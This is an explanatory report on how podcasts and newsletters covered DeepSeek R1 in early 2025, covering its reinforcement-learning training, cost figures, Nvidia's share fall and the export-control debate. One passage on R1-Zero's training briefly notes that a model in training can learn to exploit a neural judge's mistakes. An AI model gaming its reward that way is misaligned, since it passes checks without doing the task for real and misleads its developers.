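# Podcasts and newsletters on DeepSeek R1, January to February 2025

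## The release of R1, the fall in Nvidia's shares and the programmes that explained them

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of working before answering. Its weights are open, so anyone can download the learned numbers that make up the model and run it on their own machines. A week after the release, investors sold American technology shares heavily, and Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for AI, lost more market value in one day than any company ever had. Technology newsletters and podcasts spent the next two weeks explaining the fall. Their hosts and guests argued about what DeepSeek had really spent, whether US limits on chip sales to China had failed, what follows when a company gives such a model away, and how far ahead American companies still were.

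DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund called High-Flyer, released a general chat model, DeepSeek-V3, on 26 December 2024, and put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. The next day Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for AI. By Monday 27 January DeepSeek's free app was number one in Apple's US App Store. That day Nvidia lost $589 billion, or 17% of its value, according to the Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* (2025). Other shares fell too, and Fortune (2025) reported drops of over 19% for the chip designer Broadcom, more than 15% for the US-listed shares of the chipmaker TSMC, and nearly 8% for ASML, which supplies TSMC's machines.

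Some people suspected that DeepSeek had chosen these dates to upstage the inauguration, or that High-Flyer had bet on a fall in Nvidia's shares. Kevin Xu, an investor who once worked at the software company GitHub, dismissed both ideas in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: what it means and what happens next*. He said a company that wanted Western attention would hardly publish on the day after Christmas and then on inauguration day. The crash came a week after R1's release, which also makes it hard to blame on any new fact about the model. V3's training cost had been public for a month, and R1 had not changed since the 20th, though more people knew about it by the 27th.

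### How DeepSeek trained R1

Companies build a language model in two steps. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which can only continue a piece of text. Post-training then turns the base model into one that answers questions. DeepSeek did the expensive pre-training once, then post-trained the same base model in two different ways to produce the V3 chat model and R1.

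*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the second route, which began with an experiment called R1-Zero. Developers normally show a model many worked examples before training it by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek's researchers left the examples out. They gave the base model questions with checkable answers, told it to write its reasoning before its answer, and used only two rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right, or whether a program passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning sat between the proper markers. The team avoided using a second neural network as the judge because a model in training can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

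The learning rule compares answers to the same question. The model produces a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets a score called its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 answers out of 16 are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so, with limits on how far the model can move in one step and how far it can drift from a reference version. The more usual method uses a separate "critic" model, typically as big as the one in training, to estimate how good an answer should be. Using the group's average instead saves the computing resources that the critic would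 need.

Over thousands of training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each question, the score was 86.7%. The September 2024 version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 74.4% and 83.3% on the same two measures. R1-Zero was well behind o1 in competitive programming, with a rating of 1,444 against 1,843. During training its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, though nobody had given it examples of this. In one algebra problem an intermediate version stopped partway through and started again, which the researchers called an "aha moment".

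R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. The team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning.
2. They ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, as they had with R1-Zero.
3. They had the resulting model generate many answers, kept the good ones, added V3's training data on writing and factual questions, and retrained the base model on the mixture.
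4. They ran a last round of reinforcement learning on requests of every kind.

The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above OpenAI's December version of o1, and reached a programming rating of 2,029. It scored slightly below o1 on knowledge tests.

None of this surprised Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years running policy research and related teams there. He told Jordan Schneider in *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (2025) that he had spent months arguing with people who were sure o1 relied on an elaborate search procedure. He said R1 suggested that plain reinforcement learning was enough, though it did not prove that OpenAI had worked the same way. He also named other existing reasoning models, including Alibaba's QwQ and an experimental version of Google's Gemini. That corrects a widely circulated claim, made a few days later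 by the newsletter writer Ben Thompson, that o1 had been the only reasoning model on the market.

### Three Nvidia chips

Every programme had to explain which chips DeepSeek could legally buy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the first rules covered the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for China with slower links between chips. In October 2023 the US government restricted the H800 too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, kept fast links but had far less computing power. It was still legal to sell when R1 came out, but the government restricted it in April 2025.

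DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. In the *DeepSeek FAQ*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, Thompson wrote that the ban covered H100s but not H800s, which was true of sales before October 2023 but no longer true when he wrote. He also described the H800 as short of "memory bandwidth", the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, but the H800 matched the H100 in this respect. Nvidia had instead cut interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips pass data to one another. Training spreads a model over many chips that must constantly exchange results, so slow links leave chips idle. Thompson's own example was about interconnect bandwidth, since DeepSeek's engineers had set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips. Elsewhere in the FAQ he used the more accurate phrase "interchip memory bandwidth", and the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced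 that passage on his blog the next day.

### The first accounts

Thompson wrote about R1 on Tuesday 21 January, the day after its release, in Stratechery, a subscription newsletter about the strategy of technology companies. He highlighted that reasoning had emerged from reinforcement learning alone and that DeepSeek had shown the power of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. He also mentioned the low cost and the chip rules. Six days later he opened the FAQ, which he wrote as a conversation with a puzzled reader, by admitting that the post had not been enough. He stood by it, but said he had "totally failed to anticipate" how the news would affect the wider argument about the United States and China.

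Thompson wrote that he had made the same mistake in 2023, when Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. He already knew that China could make such a chip, so the phone did not surprise him, and he failed to foresee how strongly Washington would react. He concluded from both cases that the details of an achievement can matter less than what people had assumed beforehand. His admission is useful evidence about the crash because he had most of the relevant facts on 21 January and did not expect a panic.

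The FAQ reached people who would not normally read Stratechery. Gruber (2025), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, told bewildered readers to start with it. Thompson's colleague Andrew Sharp recommended sending it to relatives who kept texting questions.

Schneider had also started before the crash. He runs ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast for people who follow Chinese technology and American policy towards it. He recorded the conversation with Brundage on Friday 24 January and rushed out the transcript on Saturday because, he wrote, "terrible takes can't stand uncorrected". Brundage was objecting in particular to an opinion article which held that DeepSeek had shown export controls did not matter, so the dispute over the controls was under way before Nvidia's shares fell. Schneider attributed the uproar online to people being able to run small models distilled from R1 on a handful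 of Mac minis, in the same week that American companies were promising to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres.

### The *Hard Fork* emergency episode

*Hard Fork* is a weekly New York Times podcast for a general audience, hosted by Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer. On 27 January they released an unscheduled 24-minute special, *Your Guide to the DeepSeek Freakout* (2025). Nvidia's shares were down about 18% as they spoke. Roose thought it was a big moment in the history of AI. Newton said at the start that he would offer some reasons for calm.

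Roose said V3 had drawn notice at Christmas because a little-known Chinese company had made a good model with second-rate chips and, it said, for about $5.5 million, a figure he treated with caution. By his account, R1 came next, followed by an app that let anyone try it. DeepSeek had in fact released the app earlier in January, but R1 made it popular. People found that it was free, had no advertising and seemed about as good as ChatGPT. It also showed its reasoning, which OpenAI hid from its users. Newton expected every company to copy that feature. He said using a chatbot had been like throwing a penny into a fountain, but now people could see how the chatbot had interpreted their question and ask a better one next.

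The hosts then discussed who was frightened, starting with investors. They had assumed that a leading model required billions of dollars and vast data centres, and that the expense would keep competitors out. If an unknown company could match the leaders for a few million, there would be more competitors and lower prices. Newton objected that DeepSeek's work was cheap partly because American companies had already paid to find out what worked.

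People who worry about China feared instead that a Chinese company might be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. Roose added that R1 refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, so a Chinese lead might spread Chinese censorship around the world. Newton was wary, saying that many of those who cite China as a reason to speed up AI hold investments that would be very profitable in a conflict.

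AI safety researchers were worried about the open weights. Anyone could download and alter R1, and if a later model proved dangerous, no country or group of companies could contain it. The hosts noted that American labs at least employ safety researchers, while DeepSeek had said nothing about its approach to safety.

Newton said he was a bit less alarmed than some of the other people he was talking to. He said the cost of training and running models had been falling quickly for years, in some cases a thousandfold, and people in the industry expected it to keep falling. He added that companies could use their new data centres to answer users' requests even if training needed fewer chips, and that DeepSeek had largely reproduced techniques Americans had pioneered. But he conceded that copying now took less time, which made a lead harder to defend. Roose replied that an employee at one of the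 big companies had told him customers were already asking whether they could switch from OpenAI to DeepSeek if it cut their costs by 80%.

They thought Meta had the most to fear, since it had spent billions on its open-weight Llama models and The Information had reported that it had set up four "war rooms" to study DeepSeek. Roose wrongly said that DeepSeek had shown how to distil a model like Llama into something smaller and cheaper. DeepSeek's paper describes training Llama and other models on R1's outputs. The episode closed with a post by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient use of a resource can raise total consumption of it. The hosts found the argument plausible, but also what they would expect someone in his position to say that day.

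### The longer conversations

Later programmes had more time and more specialised guests. On 28 January ChinaTalk published Schneider, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSeek* (2025), a translation of notes from a private meeting two days earlier at which dozens of Chinese researchers and investors discussed the company. In the interview released on 30 January, Xu advised against treating DeepSeek as typical of Chinese industry because it had its own data center, a hedge fund to pay for its research, and no pressure to earn money.

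The longest discussion was episode 459 of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2025), dated 3 February and lasting five hours and sixteen minutes. Fridman interviews scientists and public figures at length. His guests were Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research company SemiAnalysis, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI who writes the blog Interconnects. Fridman said in his introduction that they had tried to define their terms for listeners outside the field, and Lambert began by explaining the difference between V3 and R1. Two days later Schneider released an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which covered export controls, distillation and how readily R1 gave out information about biological weapons.

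These programmes drew heavily on one another. Schneider was the guest on *Hard Fork*'s regular episode of 31 January. According to CNAS, the Washington think tank where he is an adjunct fellow, he explained the Chinese AI industry and the reaction inside China. Roose went on *The Daily*, the New York Times's main news podcast. Gruber, who sent his readers to Thompson, co-hosts a podcast with him. Sharp Tech, Thompson's podcast with Sharp, and ChinaTalk's notes to the Xu interview both linked to Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* before Amodei appeared on ChinaTalk. When several of these programmes agree on a point, they may well have got it from the same few people. Some of those people also had a stake in the matter, since Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and Xu runs an investment firm.

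## What DeepSeek's low cost meant, and whether it threatened Nvidia

The figure that alarmed investors comes from a table near the start of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the hours its H800 chips had spent on the final training of V3 and multiplied them by $2, its assumed hourly rental price for one H800.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
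| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours are consistent with DeepSeek's other numbers. It reported 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2.664 million for 14.8 trillion tokens, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. The dollar figure is less certain because it assumes a rate of $2 per chip-hour, which DeepSeek did not actually pay, since it trained V3 on its own machines. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* said it did not know whether $2 was the going rate in China. Each extra dollar per chip-hour would add about $2.8 million.

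DeepSeek stated that the total excluded its earlier research and its trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries and the training that turned V3's base model into R1. V3's post-training relied on reasoning examples from an early R1 model, and the table does not list the cost of making that model. Fortune nevertheless reported that DeepSeek said it had made R1 in two months for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost OpenAI.

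### Whether the figure was believable

Thompson argued in Stratechery that the burden of proof lay with the doubters, because anyone who understood V3's design could check the number. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters (the learned numbers) on each token, and he estimated that this took 333.3 billion arithmetic operations per token, which comes to about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations for 14.8 trillion tokens. He put the combined peak speed of 2,048 H800s at 3.97 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, using 8-bit numbers. At that speed, training would take 345 hours, or about 707,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours, so its chips would have averaged about 26% of their peak speed. Thompson's estimate assumes nine operations per active parameter. Researchers more often count six, which would lower the average to about 18%.

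Both percentages are plausible, because chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and V3 did some of its arithmetic in slower, more precise formats. The reported hours were therefore enough for the reported job, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek described the job honestly. Anyone can count the parameters in the downloaded weights, but outsiders cannot verify the number of tokens, as Amodei pointed out in a footnote. If DeepSeek had halved both the tokens and the hours in its report, Thompson's calculation would have given the same result.

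### One training run and a whole company

Patel and Lambert told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the figure covered a single run, and that experiments usually take two to four times as much computing as that run. At DeepSeek's own rate, the experiments would add between $11 million and $22 million for V3. Lambert also said an outsider would have to spend far more than DeepSeek to reproduce the model, because the company had kept its training data and code private.

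Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) had made the case in writing a few days earlier in *DeepSeek Debates*, comparing the $6 million to one item on a product's bill of materials. They believed DeepSeek shared about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20, with High-Flyer. About 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s. The remaining 30,000 or so were presumably H20s, though they mentioned large H20 orders without making clear how many chips had arrived. They put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

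Other people quoted the 50,000 figure, but it seems to go back to Patel alone. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Thompson guessed that Wang got this from a November 2024 post in which Patel wrote "Hopper GPUs", not H100s. Amodei made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in his essay, where he cited SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips. He guessed that the chips had cost about $1 billion and that the largest American AI companies had only two or three times as many.

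Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complained in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* (2025) that people were comparing the direct computing cost of training V3 with the full cost of creating R1, which also took engineers, data, a purpose-built cluster and a further round of training. He refused to call the V3 figure a Chinese deception, because he thought Western commentators had mostly misled themselves. He went a little far in saying that V3's true computing cost involved assembling the cluster, because DeepSeek could use the same machines for its next model, and a rental price is meant to spread the purchase cost over a machine's working life.

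These positions are mostly compatible. Thompson wrote that "you can't replicate DeepSeek the company for $5.576 million", and Amodei accepted the figure for the single training run. The main disagreement was over how surprising the low cost was. Thompson called V3 "shockingly cheap" and admitted that DeepSeek's costs had surprised him.

Amodei praised V3's engineering but called the model "on-trend at best". He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's", so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a factor of about two in computing terms, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much. If Sonnet cost $30 million, an eighth is $3.75 million, and DeepSeek spent more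 than that.

The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold annual rate, which Amodei offered as a guess. In a 2020 paper, his team had found a rate of about 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms alone. At that lower rate, the normal cost would be about $9 million, and V3 would be well ahead of the trend. Amodei used a higher rate because he thought progress had sped up and the old rate ignored better hardware. Patel and colleagues also cited a fourfold estimate. But Amodei was comparing a competitor's model with his own company's, whose exact cost he would not give.

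### Where the savings came from

DeepSeek's biggest saving in training came from a design called mixture of experts. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and most of a layer's parameters normally sit in one large block that processes every token. DeepSeek divided that block into 256 small networks, called experts, and added a shared part that processes every token. A router scores each token against every expert, picks the eight with the highest scores, and blends their outputs in proportion to those scores. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, about one eighteenth, on any one token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging models of this design.

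Routers tend to send too much work to a few experts while the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, which makes the model somewhat worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bias to the score the router uses to pick each expert. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get.

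The compressed attention memory matters most when people use the model. To write each new token, a model uses a stored "key" and "value" for every earlier token. The key helps it find relevant tokens, and the value is the information it takes from them. This store grows with the conversation and fills the chip's memory. DeepSeek's method shrinks each token's entry to one short list of numbers, plus a small piece that records its position. Learned matrices produce the short list, and others recover the keys and values from it. Patel and colleagues put the saving at about 93.3%, so the same memory holds roughly fifteen times as much text. Reasoning models benefit especially because they write a lot before they answer.

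DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers. Compared with 16-bit numbers, these double the speed in theory and take up half the space. But eight bits can represent only 256 different values, so one unusually large number can force the computer to round many small ones to zero. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes two remedies:

- The engineers gave every group of 128 values passing through the network its own scale, and did the same for every 128-by-128 block of weights, so an outlier spoils only its neighbours.
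- The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which in one test on sums of 4,096 terms produced errors of nearly 2%. The engineers moved the running total to a more precise 32-bit register after every 128 terms.

In trials of 8-bit training on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run. Patel and colleagues said leading American labs had been training in 8 bits for some time, though DeepSeek explained publicly how it did it.

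The last method made up for the H800's slow links. V3's experts sat on chips in different servers, so each token had to travel to its eight experts and back, and the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which paired one batch of text moving forward through the model with another moving backward, so that the chips could calculate for one batch while exchanging data for the other. Links inside a server carried 160 gigabytes a second, but those between servers carried only 50, so the engineers limited each token to four servers. A token crossed the slow link once per server, and the fast links then took it to the right chips.

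DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for this job. Its engineers wrote some of the instructions at a level below CUDA, the software layer that programmers normally use on Nvidia's chips. Lambert said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that few people can do this well, and that they work at DeepSeek and the leading American labs.

### Two dollars against sixty

DeepSeek charged about $2 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 per million for o1's. Patel attributed the thirtyfold gap partly to OpenAI's profit margin and partly to real efficiency. He also noted that other companies hosting R1's weights charged more than DeepSeek did, so the weights alone did not explain the low price.

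OpenAI's profit margin cannot explain the whole price gap between o1 and R1. If OpenAI kept three quarters of its price as profit, o1 would cost $15 per million tokens to run, still more than seven times what DeepSeek charged. Margin alone would explain the gap only if it were about 97%. But other prices suggest that o1 was expensive partly because it had so little competition. Patel and colleagues pointed out that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, released a month before R1, was considerably cheaper than R1, and they doubted that Google was selling it at cost. On 31 January OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, at $4.40 per million output tokens, twice R1's price. Fridman judged it similar to R1 on benchmarks.

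It is harder to explain why other companies hosting R1 charged more than DeepSeek for the same model. DeepSeek must have run it more efficiently or accepted less profit. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain market share. DeepSeek disputed this a month later with figures for its own servers, which implied that R1's price was several times the cost of the chips, though the calculation assumed that every user paid full price. The low price also came with unreliable service. Mowshowitz found that R1 slowed down as more people used it, and DeepSeek blamed a malicious attack. Comparing prices per token can also mislead, because one reasoning model may write much more than another to answer the same question.

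### The case against Nvidia

Thompson set out the investors' worry. Nvidia had two advantages over its rivals. Most AI programmers used CUDA, which works only on Nvidia's chips, and no competitor was as good at joining many chips into one large machine. American labs had little reason to economise when they could buy more chips. But DeepSeek had got excellent results from weaker hardware by careful programming. Thompson added that cheaper models might run well on single chips from AMD, whose weak point was communication between chips, or on chips built only for inference.

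Thompson also made three points in Nvidia's favor. DeepSeek's methods might achieve even more on better chips, lower prices should increase use, and reasoning models need more computing for each answer. V3 typically answers in tens or hundreds of tokens, while R1 can write thousands before it starts its answer. He still thought Nvidia's shares faced uncertainty that investors had not priced in.

Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". If a new method halves the cost of training, a company with $100 million can spend $50 million on the model it had planned, or the full $100 million on one that would have cost $200 million. He expected companies to spend the full amount, because a more capable model is worth so much more. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also said they wanted more computing power, in posts that Mowshowitz collected. All three were executives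 at companies that were raising money to buy chips. Morgan Stanley reported that, according to its industry contacts, DeepSeek had not changed anyone's plans to buy chips.

The claim that lower prices would increase use is the Jevons paradox, the subject of Nadella's late-night post. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. But if the price of a token falls by 90%, total spending on tokens rises only if people use more than ten times as many. Patel and colleagues thought the paradox "overhyped" but closer to the truth than talk of a chip glut. They also had market evidence, reporting on 31 January that DeepSeek's models had already increased demand and that H100 prices were soaring. If investors had been right about a coming glut, rental prices should have been falling. A few weeks of prices could not settle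 the long-run question, but most of the other replies were only predictions.

Nvidia's shares might also have fallen for a reason unrelated to efficiency. A poster known as Roon, whom Mowshowitz quoted, suggested that investors might have sold because they expected the US government to respond to DeepSeek's success with stricter limits on chip exports.

### R1's training bill and Nvidia's sales since

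In September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 itself at $294,000, using 512 H800 chips. CTV News described this as the company's first estimate for R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that it came on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours, about a twentieth of what V3 took.

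Amodei had written in January that making R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". Patel and colleagues had suspected that it was not, and that DeepSeek had not disclosed how much computing R1 took because the number would reveal more chips than its account implied. The training details in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* support Amodei's view. R1-Zero, the experimental first version, trained for 10,400 steps and generated 512 answers at each. Even if every answer had run to the maximum length, the total would be only about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the text in V3's pre-training. Generating text one token at a time uses chips less efficiently than reading it in bulk, but a cost of a few hundred thousand dollars is believable. Like the V3 figure, this covers chip time but not the research behind the model.

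Nvidia's sales kept growing. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that. The company expected about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

Nvidia's largest customers have also kept building. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Eastmoney's *一图看懂丨AI算力军备持续升温* (2026) puts their 2025 total at $455.8 billion. Some of the money goes to buildings and to chips that Google designs for itself, but the market for AI hardware did not shrink after R1.

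The investors who sold on 27 January were therefore wrong about demand over the next 21 months. This does not prove the Jevons argument, because nobody knows how many chips these companies would have bought if DeepSeek had never published its methods. The spending has not yet paid for itself either. Fitzgerald calculated that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, had fallen by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and that Amazon, Google and Meta had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter.

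## Whether R1 showed that export controls had failed

While the investors who sold Nvidia's shares doubted that AI would keep needing so many chips, people in Washington argued about whether the United States could still keep those chips from China. Many took R1 as proof that it could not. Their answers depended on what they thought the controls were for. If the aim was to stop every Chinese company from training a model close to the best American ones, R1 was clear evidence that the controls had failed. But most defenders of the controls wanted either to preserve an American lead or to limit how much AI China could run.

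### Thompson's case for competing

In his Stratechery FAQ, Thompson conceded that R1 had arguably made the chip ban more important, because America's lead in software was disappearing. Chips are physical objects and, unlike know-how, can be embargoed, and he thought the United States was "justified in keeping them away from China". He still ended the FAQ by arguing against relying on the ban.

He objected to the ban's side effects. He believed that earlier versions of the ban had led directly to DeepSeek's inventions. With H100s, he argued, its engineers would probably have built a larger cluster and skipped much of the work of getting around slow links. Now that those methods existed, Chinese companies could apply them to smuggled Nvidia chips or to Huawei's Ascend chips. He accepted that the ban might help in the short term, but feared that in the long run it would push China to build rivals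 to the dominant American chip and equipment companies. He wanted the United States to drop its defensive measures and compete, though he called the reasons for a wider ban "very logical". In a later Stratechery update he wrote that ending the ban "might be a mistake".

Defenders of the controls disagreed about whether the controls had caused DeepSeek's efficiency. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, thought they had made it more likely. Amodei denied that they were the main cause, because he believed DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals. Some of DeepSeek's engineering supports Thompson's argument. Its limit of four servers per token is hard to explain except as a way to reduce traffic over slow links. But mixture of experts and compressed attention memory save money on any chip, so the controls can explain only part of the efficiency.

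### The case for keeping and tightening the controls

Brundage defended the export controls before the crash, telling Schneider that "imperfect is not the same as counterproductive". He said the controls had not stopped Chinese AI and had pushed DeepSeek to economise, but that DeepSeek would still do better with more chips. If fewer chips were an advantage, he said, the United States should take them away from its own companies.

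He also quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who had told an interviewer that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. According to a leak that Xu described on ChinaTalk, Liang told China's premier the same thing in January 2025. Liang had a reason to complain about chip bans to a premier who might find him chips, but he had already made the same complaint in public.

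Brundage then argued that chips would matter even if every country had the same model. A lab with the best possible reasoning model, shrunk as far as it could go, would still want to run many copies at once, on cancer research, cybersecurity and homework, and have each copy make hundreds of attempts at a hard problem. He favoured finer export rules over cutting China off completely. These would allow civilian uses, perhaps with trackers on chips, but he said the Commerce Department lacked the staff to run them.

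Amodei wrote in his essay that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China had them too, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and industry into military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would have it alone, perhaps for a long time, because AI systems can help build better ones. Amodei thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China.

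On ChinaTalk a week later, he also argued that with a two-year lead, American developers could spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead, whereas in a close race neither side could risk pausing. The argument holds only if companies use the time for safety, which the export rules don't require.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Amodei was urging a policy that would help his own company. He called the 2026–2027 dates made up and offered to bet $100,000 that AI smarter than almost all humans would not exist by the end of 2027.

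### Patel's condition

Patel said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the controls guaranteed that China would win in the long run unless AI transformed society within roughly five to ten years.

Over a longer period he expected China's other strengths to prevail. It has more engineers and can add electricity much faster. He said the largest Chinese industrial sites already use more power than the two gigawatts planned for Stargate. The controls also give China a reason to invest heavily in its own chips. On the American side, Lambert said, Nvidia and TSMC lose sales that would have helped fund their next generation of technology, and subsidised Chinese chips may eventually compete with theirs everywhere.

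Export controls look much better over a short period. China cannot build a competitive advanced chip industry within a few years, and Patel thought computing power was the only input the United States could restrict effectively. If AI speeds up growth and research, a country that starts with more computing power will keep extending its lead.

Amodei mostly agreed with Patel about the facts. He told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but called that "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would fall between 2026 and 2030. Thompson also wrote in his FAQ that artificial general intelligence seemed close, so by Patel's reasoning Thompson should have backed the controls more firmly than he did.

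Current forecasts favour the short timetable. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If it does, it will have the necessary ability well within Patel's limit. But his condition was about changes to society, which may come later. In 2025 he guessed that something like general intelligence might exist by 2027 or 2028 but cost too much to run for wide use at first. The effect on the economy would then depend on how many chips each country had to run it.

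### Training a model and serving it

Lambert saw few ways to stop China from training good models, because a determined company can get 2,000 chips. He thought the controls could do more to limit how much AI China used, since running a service on the scale of ChatGPT might take 100,000 chips. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, and Sihao Huang made a similar case in a guest post on ChinaTalk. They estimated that AI companies use 60–80% of their computing power for deployment, which means running models for users and for their own work. Companies also use their models to write training data for the next ones, so a shortage of chips for deployment eventually slows training too.

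Reasoning models make this more important. Lambert's example was o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024. He said it had made about 1,000 attempts at each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI, for $5 to $20 a puzzle, but he had combined the number of attempts from one setting with the price of another. The ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in its December 2024 results that six attempts cost about $20 a puzzle. Making 1,024 attempts took about 172 times as much computing, which comes to thousands of dollars a puzzle.

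Patel said DeepSeek did not have enough chips to serve R1. According to him, it had stopped accepting new users, and those who got through received fewer than five tokens a second. These problems are weaker evidence of a chip shortage than they seem because, as Heim and Huang noted, companies with far more computing power had also suffered failures when demand jumped.

The rules of January 2025 were also badly suited to Lambert's goal of limiting the use of AI, because they still let Nvidia sell China the H20, one of the best chips for running models. To generate each new token, a chip must read the model and the stored record of the conversation from its memory, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 had faster memory than the H100.

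Patel overstated the H20's computing power. He said it was a third of the H100's on paper and half or more in practice, but in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* of August 2025, Heim put it at a seventh. Heim did confirm that the H20's memory was excellent, with a bandwidth of four terabytes a second, compared with 3.2 for Huawei's Ascend 910C.

### Whether January 2025 was too early to judge

DeepSeek could buy H800s because American officials had misjudged Nvidia. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Washington think tank CSIS, explained the mistake in testimony to a House committee in April 2025. The rules of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and link speed. Officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a better chip that was still legal. But Nvidia builds spare circuits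 into its chips so that it can switch off faulty parts. It used the same feature to slow the links on finished A100s, the predecessors of the H100, by blowing tiny fuses. The H800 was the equivalent version of the H100.

Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia's total sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year ending that month.

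Heim and Huang therefore dated the real controls from October 2023 and thought it was too early to call them ineffective. Data centres last for years, so a ban on new chips takes time to have an effect. Chinese companies were still running clusters of tens of thousands of chips bought before the ban, while American companies were building clusters of hundreds of thousands. The controls would be tested when the Chinese companies needed to expand.

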